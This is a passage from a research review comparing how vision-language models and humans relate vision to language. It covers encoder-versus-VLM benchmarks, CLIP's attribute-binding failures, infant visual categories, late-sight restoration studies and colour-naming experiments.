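Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, had earlier compared VLMs with their own vision encoders. They used four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. Each came joined to the language model Vicuna. For matching tasks, they tested the encoder alone by comparing its patch vectors for the marked points. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's output to estimate distances, then checked which of two objects it placed nearer. They also put every question to the VLM with a blank picture. Here are the results for two of the encoders, in per cent:

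| Task | DINOv2 alone | VLM with DINOv2 | Same, blank picture | CLIP alone | VLM with CLIP | Same, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Which of two objects is nearer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
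| Matching artistic style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Finding the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most tasks the picture barely improved the VLMs' answers, and they favoured much the same options with a blank picture as with a real one. The encoder trained without captions lost more than CLIP did on every task except artistic style, so training the encoder on captions can't explain the loss.

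DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when tested alone, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any of them. Fu and colleagues therefore think it may be premature to conclude from VLM scores that CLIP-style training makes the best encoders. The same caution applies to the controlled comparisons of captioned and image-only training, because most of them ranked encoders by a VLM's answers.

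Fu and colleagues then looked for where the model stops using the visual information. Accuracy generally held up when they compared patch vectors inside the connector and the language model, though in some tasks it fell at the last layer. Adding a few trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model helped most and increased its attention to the marked points.

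That result is less surprising given that Fu and colleagues describe these VLMs as having a trained connector between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, so the language model was never adjusted to use visual vectors. But three VLMs whose developers had trained all the parts together (Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL) also did worse than their encoders, so the finding is not limited to VLMs with frozen parts. All of these are early open models. In at least one newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the loss is small for object parts that have names, with its reasoned answers scoring within about three points of its internal states.

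*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) located a similar failure in the same place. It tested whether VLMs could judge a surface's slant from changes in its texture, which is hard to put into words. Linear probes on the vision modules of four VLMs, each with a different kind of encoder, suggested that the modules contained the geometric information and that the failure arose where vision meets language. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, got models to use such neglected information without any training. Highlighting the image regions that a model's deep layers already attended to improved accuracy in four families of VLM.

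### Answers that follow expectation

When a VLM makes little use of a picture, it may instead base its answer on what usually goes with the words in the question. Shahgir and colleagues, citing An Vo and colleagues' *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, say that VLMs inherit such habits from their language models. If asked to count the legs of a dog shown with five, a model with this bias would give the usual number, four.

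Optical illusions are a convenient test because the internet is full of famous examples and their solutions. In many, two lines look unequal but are the same length. If researchers lengthen one line, the right answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models kept their old answer after such changes, so a high score on the original illusions may reflect memory. It lists several possible causes besides expectations from language, including low image resolution and training that never rewards changing an answer when the picture changes.

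*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) tested whether open and commercial VLMs could say which of several things is nearest. All of them scored at about chance, however strong the visual cues and however realistic the scene. Changes to the wording affected their answers significantly more than changes to the picture did.

Names also matter for recalling facts. A VLM shown a photograph of an actor may fail on "What year was this actor born?" but succeed when the question includes the actor's name. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to sort a model's mistakes. If the model recognises the actor but gets the date right only after reading the name, it has stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. The paper cites earlier work that found such failures happen because the language model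 identifies the person in layers too late for it to look up the fact. Asking the model to name the person first improved its answers. Converting a picture into a word can therefore help with factual questions, since the facts came mostly from text.

### Puzzles for young children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *BabyVision* to test visual skills that children acquire before or alongside language. They wrote 388 questions of 22 types, drawing on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The tasks include finding the identical figure among near-copies, following one line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. The researchers discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge.

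Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The models differed widely on some types of question. On the tangled lines, Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while most of the others scored at or near zero. No model did well at counting blocks, where the best score was 20.5% and the adults made no mistakes.

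Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) took a shorter version with 20 questions during one class period. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison is rough, since each answer is worth five points and all the children came from one school. The questions on the full test average 26 words, so the youngest children may also have scored lower than their vision alone would allow because they didn't fully understand the questions.

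Chen, Xie and colleagues attribute the models' failures to language. They argue that a person compares two outlines directly, while the model turns each into a description and loses the exact curve. Some of the model reasoning they reproduce fits this explanation. For example, Gemini chose the wrong piece to complete a pattern after describing one option as having a "shoulder" and another a "narrow neck".

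If putting the answer into words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better. The researchers adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which had to circle the odd item or trace the path on the picture. The best of the three generators got 18.3% right, and none solved a maze. The two sets of questions aren't directly comparable, and a generator can fail because it draws badly, but the result doesn't support the idea that these tasks become easy when the answer doesn't have to be in words.

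These scores date from January 2026, and models have advanced since. Alibaba Cloud lists two BabyVision scores for its Qwen3.5 model, 52.3 and 43.3, beside the 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. One newer model has matched people on a demanding spatial task, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which an AI agent draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of the interior. On a scale from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, equal to the human score. All the other models scored lower, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Rooms and doors have names, so the test doesn't show how these models would do with squiggles, but it is a reason not to assume the January scores describe models at the end of 2026.

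Some of the failures may have little to do with names. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that VLMs are weak at visual tasks that must be done one step at a time. Its evidence is that VLMs do worst on the tasks that take people longest, and the long times suggest that people solve those tasks by moving attention from item to item. This explains errors with mazes and tangled lines better than a lack of names does. It explains errors with squiggles less well, because the familiar shapes required the same steps and caused almost no errors.

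Both explanations apply to counting. VLMs counted objects better when each had its own colour, probably because the models could refer to them separately, as "the red one" and "the green one". If so, the models were using words to keep track of objects, which people can do by pointing or looking.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

The strongest form of coupling would be a visual representation that combines parts the way a sentence does. Studies from 2022 and 2023 suggested that CLIP falls far short of this. They found that it often treats a caption as an unordered "bag of words" and can't tell "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) confirmed the finding and traced its cause.

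They first gave CLIP pictures of two objects and asked it to choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. On three sets of computer-made scenes it was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They then examined each encoder separately, training a linear probe for every kind of object to predict its attribute, such as the colour of the cube, from the embedding of the whole scene. On combinations absent from the training set, the probes were 95% to 99% accurate with image embeddings and 99% to 100% with text embeddings.

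Chance in these tests is 12% or 25%, but a probe can beat that even if the embedding doesn't link colours to objects. If the embedding recorded only "red, blue, cube, sphere", the probe could narrow the cube's colour to two options and be right half the time. For a stricter baseline, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise all the attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, while probes on CLIP reached 96% and 100% on the same scenes. The evidence that CLIP links colours to shapes is therefore solid for images and somewhat weaker for text.

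Both encoders can represent the link while the comparison between them misses it. Suppose an image embedding is (1, b, 0) and a caption embedding is (1, 0, c). The first number stands for the colours and shapes present. The others record which colour goes with which shape, with b and c equal to 1 for one arrangement and −1 for the other. The two embeddings multiply to 1 whether or not the arrangements agree, because each encoder records the arrangement in a place where the other has a zero. Exchanging the last two numbers of the caption embedding changes the product to

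(1, b, 0) · (1, c, 0) = 1 + bc

which is 2 when the arrangements agree and 0 when they don't.

Koishigarina and colleagues applied a remedy of this kind. They left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the caption embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. CLIP then matched attributes to objects considerably better on several tests, including SugarCrepe. The theory of the contrastive loss predicts the original weakness, since ordinary web captions rarely come with a swapped version to compare against.

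Li, Koh and Du (2025), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that VLMs using CLIP's image encoder did significantly better than CLIP itself on tasks involving composition, spatial relations and fine detail. The encoder had picked up the relevant information, and a language model could extract some of it where CLIP's matching could not. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that VLMs use less information than their encoders provide, because a VLM can recover more than CLIP's matching does and still leave a good deal unused.

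Any visual system that can tell a red cube beside a blue sphere from a blue cube beside a red sphere has to link colours with shapes, even if it was never trained on language, so these results don't show that CLIP's vision is sentence-like. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings each encode which colour goes with which shape, but CLIP fails to match this information between the two. Training on captions therefore tied vision to language less closely for this kind of structure than for single objects.

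### Concrete and abstract captions

Comparing CLIP with people shows another limit to what matching teaches. *Semantic bias in image-text matching in humans versus vision-language pretraining AI models* compared which words and which parts of a picture people and CLIP attended to when matching pictures with captions. CLIP leaned towards concrete words, which name visible things, while people attended more to abstract words. CLIP's attention to words was closer to people's for concrete captions than for abstract ones. Its attention to the picture was about equally close to theirs for both, because what people looked at depended mainly on whether they tended to explore a picture or focus on one part of it.

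The researchers suggest that contrastive training gives CLIP little grasp of abstract concepts or of how words depend on their context. The theory of the loss offers a reason: a word like "hope" could go with almost any picture, so it helps match images to captions far less than "dog" does. In this experiment, people drew on more of language than CLIP did when interpreting the pictures. CLIP's vision is tied mainly to words for things a camera can record.

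### Encoder, connector, language model or training data

The naming advantage could arise at any stage of a VLM, but the evidence is strongest against the encoder being the main source. Encoders contained the information needed for matching and depth tasks whether or not they were trained on captions, and VLMs built on either kind failed to use it. Takishita, Gala and colleagues also report in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in CLIP's features. The encoder may still contribute, however. Shahgir and colleagues found that unknown faces and painters were less distinct in Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states than known ones. They measured those states inside the language model, so the difference could have arisen there or earlier.

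The connector seems to matter least. Fu and colleagues could still read the visual information after it, and tuning it helped less than tuning the language model. This suggests that most of the visual detail goes unused in the language model.

The language model most likely behaves this way because of its training data. Captions and questions about pictures mostly concern things that people have words for. A model can handle them by naming what it sees and then working with the words, and few of them require it to compare two things that nobody has named. The small models improved so much after 1,000 matching exercises because they could not solve them by naming what they saw. If this is right, replacing the contrastive stage with one that trains the encoder to predict text would not fix the problem, because the language model would still be trained on the same kind of questions.

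Shahgir and colleagues did not test a VLM built on an encoder like DINOv2, so their results can't show whether contrastive training adds to the naming advantage. Fu and colleagues used DINOv2 but did not separate parts that have names from parts that don't.

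## Human vision before and without language

Children begin to link spoken words with the things they see at about six to nine months, according to *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A younger infant's visual categories therefore can't come from knowing what things are called. Adult vision is harder to interpret because adults have had decades of language. Some of the best evidence comes from people who lost either language or visual recognition through brain damage but kept the other.

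### Categories at two months

Infants can't report what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a typical experiment, a baby sees pictures of one kind until it loses interest, and then a picture of another kind. If it looks longer at the new kind, it must have noticed a difference. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* notes that looking times show that infants can tell faces from objects at some point between 4 and 10 months. But young infants also look at whatever is most striking, so a long look doesn't reveal what the baby noticed.

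Brain scans don't depend on the baby's behaviour in this way. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports usable fMRI scans from 9 of 17 infants aged 3 to 8 months, who watched films of faces, scenes, bodies and objects. In eight of the nine, some areas responded more to faces and others more to scenes, in much the same layout as in adults.

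A much larger study started at two months. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, collected usable data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. Everyone was awake and looked at pictures from twelve categories, including cats, birds, trees, towels and shopping carts, with three different pictures of each. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the infants' brain responses with those of adults. They also tested whether the responses separated animals from other things, and large objects from small ones, after removing the effects of the pictures' colour, size, elongation and compactness. The figures are correlations:

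| Comparison | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with adults, ventral visual cortex | 0.58 | 0.65 | – |
| Agreement with adults, lateral object area | 0.12 | 0.30 | – |
| Animals apart from other things, ventral visual cortex | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Large objects apart from small ones, ventral visual cortex | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Two-month-olds already separated animals from other things, though much less sharply than nine-month-olds. Participants of every age grouped rubber ducks with the animals. Adults know that a rubber duck isn't alive, so this grouping seems to follow how things look rather than what people know about them.

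The lateral object area, on the side of the brain, responds to objects in adults. In two-month-olds, its responses varied so much from baby to baby that they showed no common pattern, although the signal there was about as clean as in early visual areas. Categories can evidently form in the ventral visual cortex before this area matures.

O'Doherty and colleagues showed the same pictures to AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. A trained AlexNet matched the infants' responses better than one with random weights, and a version trained without labels gave similar results. Infants' categories therefore resemble those a network can learn from pictures alone, which agrees with the training experiments on image-only encoders.

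The infant data have weaknesses. Two babies' responses were barely more alike when they saw matching pictures than when they saw different ones, so the patterns appeared only after the researchers averaged over thousands of pairs of scans. The researchers also chose the twelve categories partly because adults' brain responses to them differed most clearly, which may have made adult-like structure easier to find. The study cannot show whether the babies learned these categories in their first two months or were born with them. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience explains everything, since two-month-olds still see detail and colour poorly.

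### Colours before colour words

Colour is a good test of whether names create categories, because hues blend into one another without gaps. In 2017, Skelton and colleagues tested infants aged 4 to 6 months. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalyses their data, explains that each baby saw one hue repeatedly and then a new one, with a separate group for each of 13 pairs of hues. A category boundary lies between two hues if infants treat the second as new. The results suggested that infants have categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple, as *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports, but not for pink.

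Brain responses also support this. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of infants aged 5 to 7 months. The infants saw a colour that alternated every second or so, either between green and blue or between two greens that were just as far apart on a standard colour scale. Areas towards the back and sides of both hemispheres responded more to the change from green to blue, but the occipital region, where visual processing in the cortex begins, did not.

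Evidence from macaques complicates this account. Macaques encode colour with the same visual systems as humans, so if those systems produced colour categories by themselves, macaques should have them too. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, found that macaques share no colour categories with one another, although one monkey had a category of its own. They infer that an individual can form colour categories on its own, but that a group needs something like language to share them.

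The infants had no language, yet their colour categories agreed well enough to show up in group results. Human infants may have something that macaques lack, or noticing a change of hue may be a weaker test of a category than the one the monkeys faced. Some colour categories may also depend more on learned knowledge than others do. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* describes patients who were losing their general knowledge of the world. They could still tell similar hues apart, but their perception and memory of secondary colours had deteriorated, while those of primary colours were spared. A few broad colour groups probably come before words, and finer ones seem to need knowledge acquired later.

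### Learning to see by moving

Experiments on movement show how much experience without words can shape vision. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that the kittens spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement pulled the other around in a carrier, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then placed the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface that appears to drop away on one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the deep side from the shallow one, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

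Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) review the follow-up experiments in *Rediscovering Richard Held*. In one, each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. It later passed the visual cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. This rules out the explanation that passive kittens failed because they had become too timid to move, since the same kitten passed with its other eye.

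Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and one group suspected that the passive kittens had simply been bored. That group gave some carried kittens toy cars to watch and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both sets of kittens learned to judge depth without walking. Kittens that had the same light but nothing to hold their attention did not. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* also relays the argument that the passive kittens may have seen the cliff normally but not learned to connect what they saw with what their legs should do. The experiments are therefore good evidence that kittens need to engage with what they see, but weaker evidence that they need to walk.

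Held found a similar pattern in human adults who wore prisms that shifted everything to one side. They adjusted when they walked about, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair or when they steered it themselves. Some later studies found adjustment without any movement, and attention may explain part of the effect here too.

Researchers can't restrict how human infants move for an experiment, but infants develop motor skills at different ages, so researchers can compare those who have a skill with those who don't. In 2010, Soska, Adolph and Johnson showed infants aged four and a half to seven and a half months a solid object from a limited range of angles, then tested whether they expected it to have a back. Infants who could sit unaided, and who turned objects over in their hands while looking at them, were more likely to expect one. Sitting unaided frees infants' hands to turn objects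 over, which lets them see the far side.

Crawling seems to change how infants react to depth. Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992) lowered babies towards the deep side of a visual cliff. The heart rates of babies who crawled went up, a sign of wariness, but those of babies the same age who didn't crawl yet did not. Infants who crawl early may be ahead in other ways too, but babies who couldn't crawl and had moved around in baby-walkers also showed the wariness, which suggests that moving around contributes to it.

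Needham, Barrett and Peterman gave three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things reliably, mittens that stuck to toys. After about two weeks of short sessions at home, they explored new objects more, with both their eyes and their hands, than babies without the mittens. *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, a review, likewise describes the links between seeing and acting as building up through repeated experience with objects.

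Smith and Gasser drew six general lessons from such findings in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), arguing that intelligence grows out of a body's activity in the world. The lessons included using several senses at once, developing step by step and exploring. The last was to learn a language, which they thought changes what a child can learn afterwards. An image encoder, by contrast, is trained on pictures in random order, and nothing it does affects which picture comes next.

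### Gaining sight late

In 1688, the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight on first seeing them. Nearly fifty years after the kitten experiment, Held helped test this with Project Prakash, which treats curable blindness in India and studies how its patients learn to see. The researchers tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of surgery on their first eye. None could make out shapes before surgery.

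Each patient felt or saw a toy block and then chose it from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they did both by touch and 92% when they did both by sight, so they could see the difference between the blocks. When they felt the first block and chose by sight, they were right 58% of the time, close to the 50% they would get by guessing. The researchers retested three of them with new blocks, in one case five days later. These three had improved to about 80% without any training in between, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

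These patients had talked for years, handled objects and heard people talk about them, but this didn't let them recognise by sight what they had just felt. Their improvement was too fast for the brain to have rewired itself extensively, as the neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone told reporters, so they weren't starting from nothing.

In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested two boys in Ethiopia who had been blind from birth in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each matched touched shapes to seen ones correctly in 9 of 10 trials. Guessing would produce that score about once in a hundred attempts. By then the boys had been seeing for about as long as the patient in India who took the second test after five days, so their scores need not contradict the earlier result.

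In another test, the children had to find the odd one out among six figures, such as a triangle among four-sided shapes. The two boys were right 53% of the time. Two children of similar age who had recently lost the sight of one eye scored 38%, and guessing would give about 17%. Maimon and colleagues think that people have intuitions about geometry that don't depend on having seen, though four children are far too few to establish this. Unlike four of the five children with recent injuries, the boys couldn't combine the views from both eyes to perceive depth. Some parts of vision apparently need early visual experience, which neither touch nor language can replace.

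Philosophers still disagree about whether tests on such patients can answer Molyneux's question. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* describes John Schwenkler's objection that the patients in India may not yet have seen the blocks as solid shapes. They could have matched the blocks by sight using simple features, such as the number of lines. If so, their failure to match touch with sight may reflect immature vision rather than a missing link between the senses.

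### Losing language and losing recognition

In adults, brain damage can impair visual recognition while sparing language. A patient known as HJA, whom Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch described in the 1980s, had visual agnosia after a stroke. People with this condition can see but can't recognise what they are looking at. HJA could copy drawings accurately, but he guessed that a drawing of a carrot might be some sort of brush. When the researchers asked him what a carrot was, he gave a full and fluent definition.

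Ivanova and colleagues (2021) tested two people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language after brain damage that leaves people barely able to speak or understand speech. The two patients did very badly at matching sentences to pictures, but they could judge almost as well as healthy people whether a drawing showed a plausible event, such as a police officer arresting a criminal rather than the other way round. To do this, they had to recognise the figures and work out who was doing what to whom.

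The same researchers scanned healthy adults judging such drawings, and the language network responded, though less than to sentences. So a language area can be active while a person looks at a picture without being necessary for understanding it, which a scan alone couldn't have shown.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. They pointed out that the brain's language network responds strongly to language but little or not at all to arithmetic, logical problems and many other kinds of reasoning. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason in these ways. If reasoning doesn't need the language network, recognising a cup probably doesn't either.

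Cases such as HJA and the two people with aphasia together make a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A and kept B, and another has lost B and kept A. One patient alone would be much weaker evidence. If recognising objects were easier than using language, moderate damage to a single system that served both could destroy language and spare recognition, but it couldn't also produce a patient like HJA. Together, the cases show that, in an adult, each ability can work without some of the brain tissue that the other needs.

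The double dissociation doesn't show that vision and language developed independently. HJA and the people with aphasia had used language for decades before their injuries, so it could have shaped their visual categories, and those categories could have survived its loss. The dissociation also doesn't show that the two abilities have no effect on each other in a healthy brain. It isn't even conclusive evidence of two separate systems, because David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to different parts of a single trained network can produce a double dissociation. Two separate systems could also group things in the same way, as CLIP's two encoders partly do. The infants are better evidence than the patients on whether vision starts out independent of language.

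### How often words match what a child sees

When children begin to learn words, the match between what they hear and what they see is poor. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured it in 325 hours of speech from the homes of 19 children aged 5 to 36 months, who wore head cameras. All the families spoke only English and lived in the United States.

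To score so much material, the researchers used CLIP itself. For each utterance, they computed the cosine similarity between the words and video frames sampled once per second, and kept the highest score. To check the method, they asked 80 people to match an utterance to one of four frames, or a frame to one of four utterances. People did better when CLIP's score was higher, and were right about half the time at a score of 0.25. The researchers counted scores of about 0.24 or higher as close matches.

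By this measure, 12.64% of what adults said closely matched something the child could see, with a range of about 8% to 16% across families. Close matches tended to be remarks like "There's your green chair". Much of the rest was conversation between adults or talk about things that weren't there, such as cows the child would see on a trip to Ohio. Longer utterances and more concrete words matched better. Tan and colleagues expected the match to worsen as children grew older and the talk became more abstract, but they found a slight decline only for the longest utterances.

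The figure is an estimate, and some errors lower it. The software that transcribed the speech got roughly a third of the words wrong. CLIP processed only the middle of each frame, so it could miss the text of a picture book at the edge. A parent may also name a toy a second or two before the child turns to it, and the method doesn't count these cases. Other errors could raise the figure. For example, CLIP gave a fairly high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen where no fork was visible.

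Even if the true share were double, the contrast with an image encoder would still be very large. Counting repeats, CLIP was trained on billions of images, each paired with text someone had written for it. A child hears a few loosely timed remarks about a scene it is already looking at. If children had to rely on such remarks to learn which visual differences between things matter, they would have very little to learn from.

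### A model trained on one child's recordings

Vong and colleagues tested how much a contrastive model could learn from input of this kind. Their data came from one boy, Sam, who sometimes wore a camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, which covered about 1% of his waking life in that period. If Sam's home was like those that Tan and colleagues studied, fewer than 5,000 of these utterances would closely match what he saw.

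The model had an image encoder and a much simpler text encoder, which averaged the embeddings of the words in an utterance. InfoNCE trained it to match frames with what someone was saying at the time. In the main test, the model received a word and four frames from Sam's recordings, and had to choose the frame that showed the thing. These are the scores on 22 everyday concepts, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs":

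| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's recordings | 61.6% |
| The same, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% |
| The same, with a random, untrained image encoder | 38.0% |
| CLIP, without further training | 66.7% |
| Linear probe trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Vong and colleagues conclude that a learner can pick up many first words by tracking which words and sights occur together, without inborn assumptions about what words mean. They claim only that the information is there, not that children learn this way. The model did much worse with photographs of single objects on a white background, getting 34.7% right over 64 concepts, while CLIP was almost perfect. One directly labelled frame was worth at least seven naturally occurring examples.

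The image encoder first learned from Sam's frames alone, by a self-supervised method, and the researchers then froze all of it except a final matrix multiplication. The model therefore attached words to visual features that had already formed without them, which is roughly the order in which an infant learns. CLIP's two encoders, by contrast, learn together from the start. Replacing the pretrained features with random ones lowered accuracy by 24 points, but a version trained from scratch still reached 58.3%, so the order of training wasn't essential to the score.

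*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examined individual units in the model's image encoder and found some that could be used to recognise things outside the training vocabulary. Vong and colleagues compared how similar the 22 concepts were to one another as pictures and as words, and found only partial agreement, with a correlation of 0.37.

Several researchers have asked how much this has to do with children. In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Linda Smith, who wrote the 2005 paper with Gasser, called the study an elegant demonstration but not sufficient evidence of how a child learns. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist, pointed out that it covers only nouns for physical things, while children also learn verbs and abstract words early. The model's mistakes aren't childlike either. It recognised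 sand and cars very well but did no better than chance with hands. Sam's family mostly said "hand" when he was playing in sand, so the model linked the word to the sand. A child told about its hand can feel which thing the word refers to.

One child could have been a special case, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used software to transcribe 500 hours of video from Sam and two other children. They trained separate models on each child and tested them on 41 concepts. The best model for each child got 51%, 49% and 43% right, and the lowest score came from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Training on three and a half times as many utterances from Sam raised accuracy on the original test only from 56.9% to 63.2%.

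Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that models like these don't learn the way a child does, and that we therefore can't draw conclusions about children from them. For instance, they go through the same recordings many times in random order, while a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) answers that point with a model that received the recordings once, in order, and still learned to match words with things. In *Objects Before Words* (2026), Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues built a model that first picks out the objects in view and follows them for a short time around each utterance, then matches the words to the objects instead of to a whole frame. It beat Vong and colleagues' model by 2.6 points on a 15-concept version of the test. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that seeing objects before learning their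 names helps.

None of these changes gives the model a body. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns passively, from footage that depends on what Sam did. The model benefited from Sam's choices, because he turned towards things, picked them up and brought them close to his face, and his parents talked about what interested him.

### Free of words but not isolated

Early vision doesn't depend on words, but other things shape it, including evolution. O'Doherty and colleagues point out that cells in the retina already have a structure that suits the edges in natural scenes, and they propose that the ventral visual cortex may likewise be prepared to tell categories apart. If so, a two-month-old's vision would partly depend on what its ancestors saw.

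The other senses also contribute. Maimon and colleagues cite studies of blind people who learned to use devices that turn images into sound. When these people identified objects, letters or numbers by ear, the brain areas that specialise in those categories in sighted people became active. These areas can evidently process a category without input from the eyes. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the lateral object area matures late partly because it also represents what people do with objects, which infants can't learn until their motor skills improve.

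An infant's vision develops together with touch, hearing and movement, and a CLIP encoder's develops together with text, so neither learns from vision alone. These other inputs can influence which differences between things a visual system picks up. A ball and an orange look much alike, but a baby who has handled both has reasons besides their names to treat them differently.

Adults with language also arrange what infants see. They choose the toys, picture books and furniture, most of which belong to categories that have names. Language similarly influences the choice of images used to train image-only encoders and to test infants. O'Doherty and colleagues chose their twelve categories to correspond to words that children learn early. Their results show that two-month-olds have visual categories that later match words. Testing whether infants also have categories that no word matches, and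 whether these fade as they learn to talk, would require pictures chosen in some other way.

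## Whether language shapes adult human vision

Infants sort what they see into categories before they know any words, but adults have spent decades naming things, which could have changed their visual system. Alternatively, words could help only when people compare, remember or report something, without changing vision itself. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these possibilities with behavioural experiments. More recently, neuroscientists have compared CLIP and image-only networks to see which group pictures more like the visual cortex does.

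### Two Russian blues

Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*). In 2007, Winawer and colleagues showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares at a time and asked which of the two lower squares matched the upper one. Russian speakers answered faster when the two lower squares had different Russian names than when both had the same name. English speakers showed no such difference with the same colours, so the colours alone can't explain the Russian speakers' advantage.

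The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse a string of digits silently during the task. It remained when they had to remember a spatial pattern, which is also distracting but doesn't use words. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their vision at the boundary between the two blues, rehearsing digits should have made no difference. More likely, the speakers named the colours to themselves and the names helped them decide.

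The advantage was a small difference in response times, and other laboratories have had trouble reproducing similar effects. In 2006, Gilbert and colleagues reported that English speakers were quicker to find a patch of colour among patches with a different colour name, but only when it appeared on the right, the side that the left hemisphere sees first. Since the left hemisphere usually handles language, this looked like evidence that colour names affect perception. Witzel and Gegenfurtner failed to reproduce the result in 2011, and so did Brown, Lindsey and Guckes. In 2020, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes revisited the Russian blues and argued that language has only a limited influence on telling colours apart.

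### Whether labels change seeing or judging

The psychologist Gary Lupyan has studied whether names affect other kinds of seeing. In 2007, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland taught people to sort pictures of two kinds of alien into those to approach and those to avoid. Some learners also got a made-up name for each kind. All the learners found out after each answer whether they were right, so the names added no information, but the people who got names learned faster. In 2013, Lupyan and Ward hid pictures from awareness by showing a picture to one eye and flickering patterns to the other. People were better at detecting the hidden picture after hearing the right word, such as "pumpkin", and worse after hearing a wrong one.

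In 2016, Firestone and Scholl reviewed claims that beliefs, wishes or words alter perception, and argued that none of the evidence was convincing. They pointed out that many of the experiments measure what people say about a picture, not how it looks to them. In one of their examples, people judged hills to be steeper when they wore a heavy backpack. The effect disappeared when other researchers gave people an unrelated reason for the backpack, so the original participants had probably guessed what the experimenters expected. Firestone and Scholl also argued that some effects work through attention or memory. For example, a word may help someone recognise a faint shape without changing how the shape looks.

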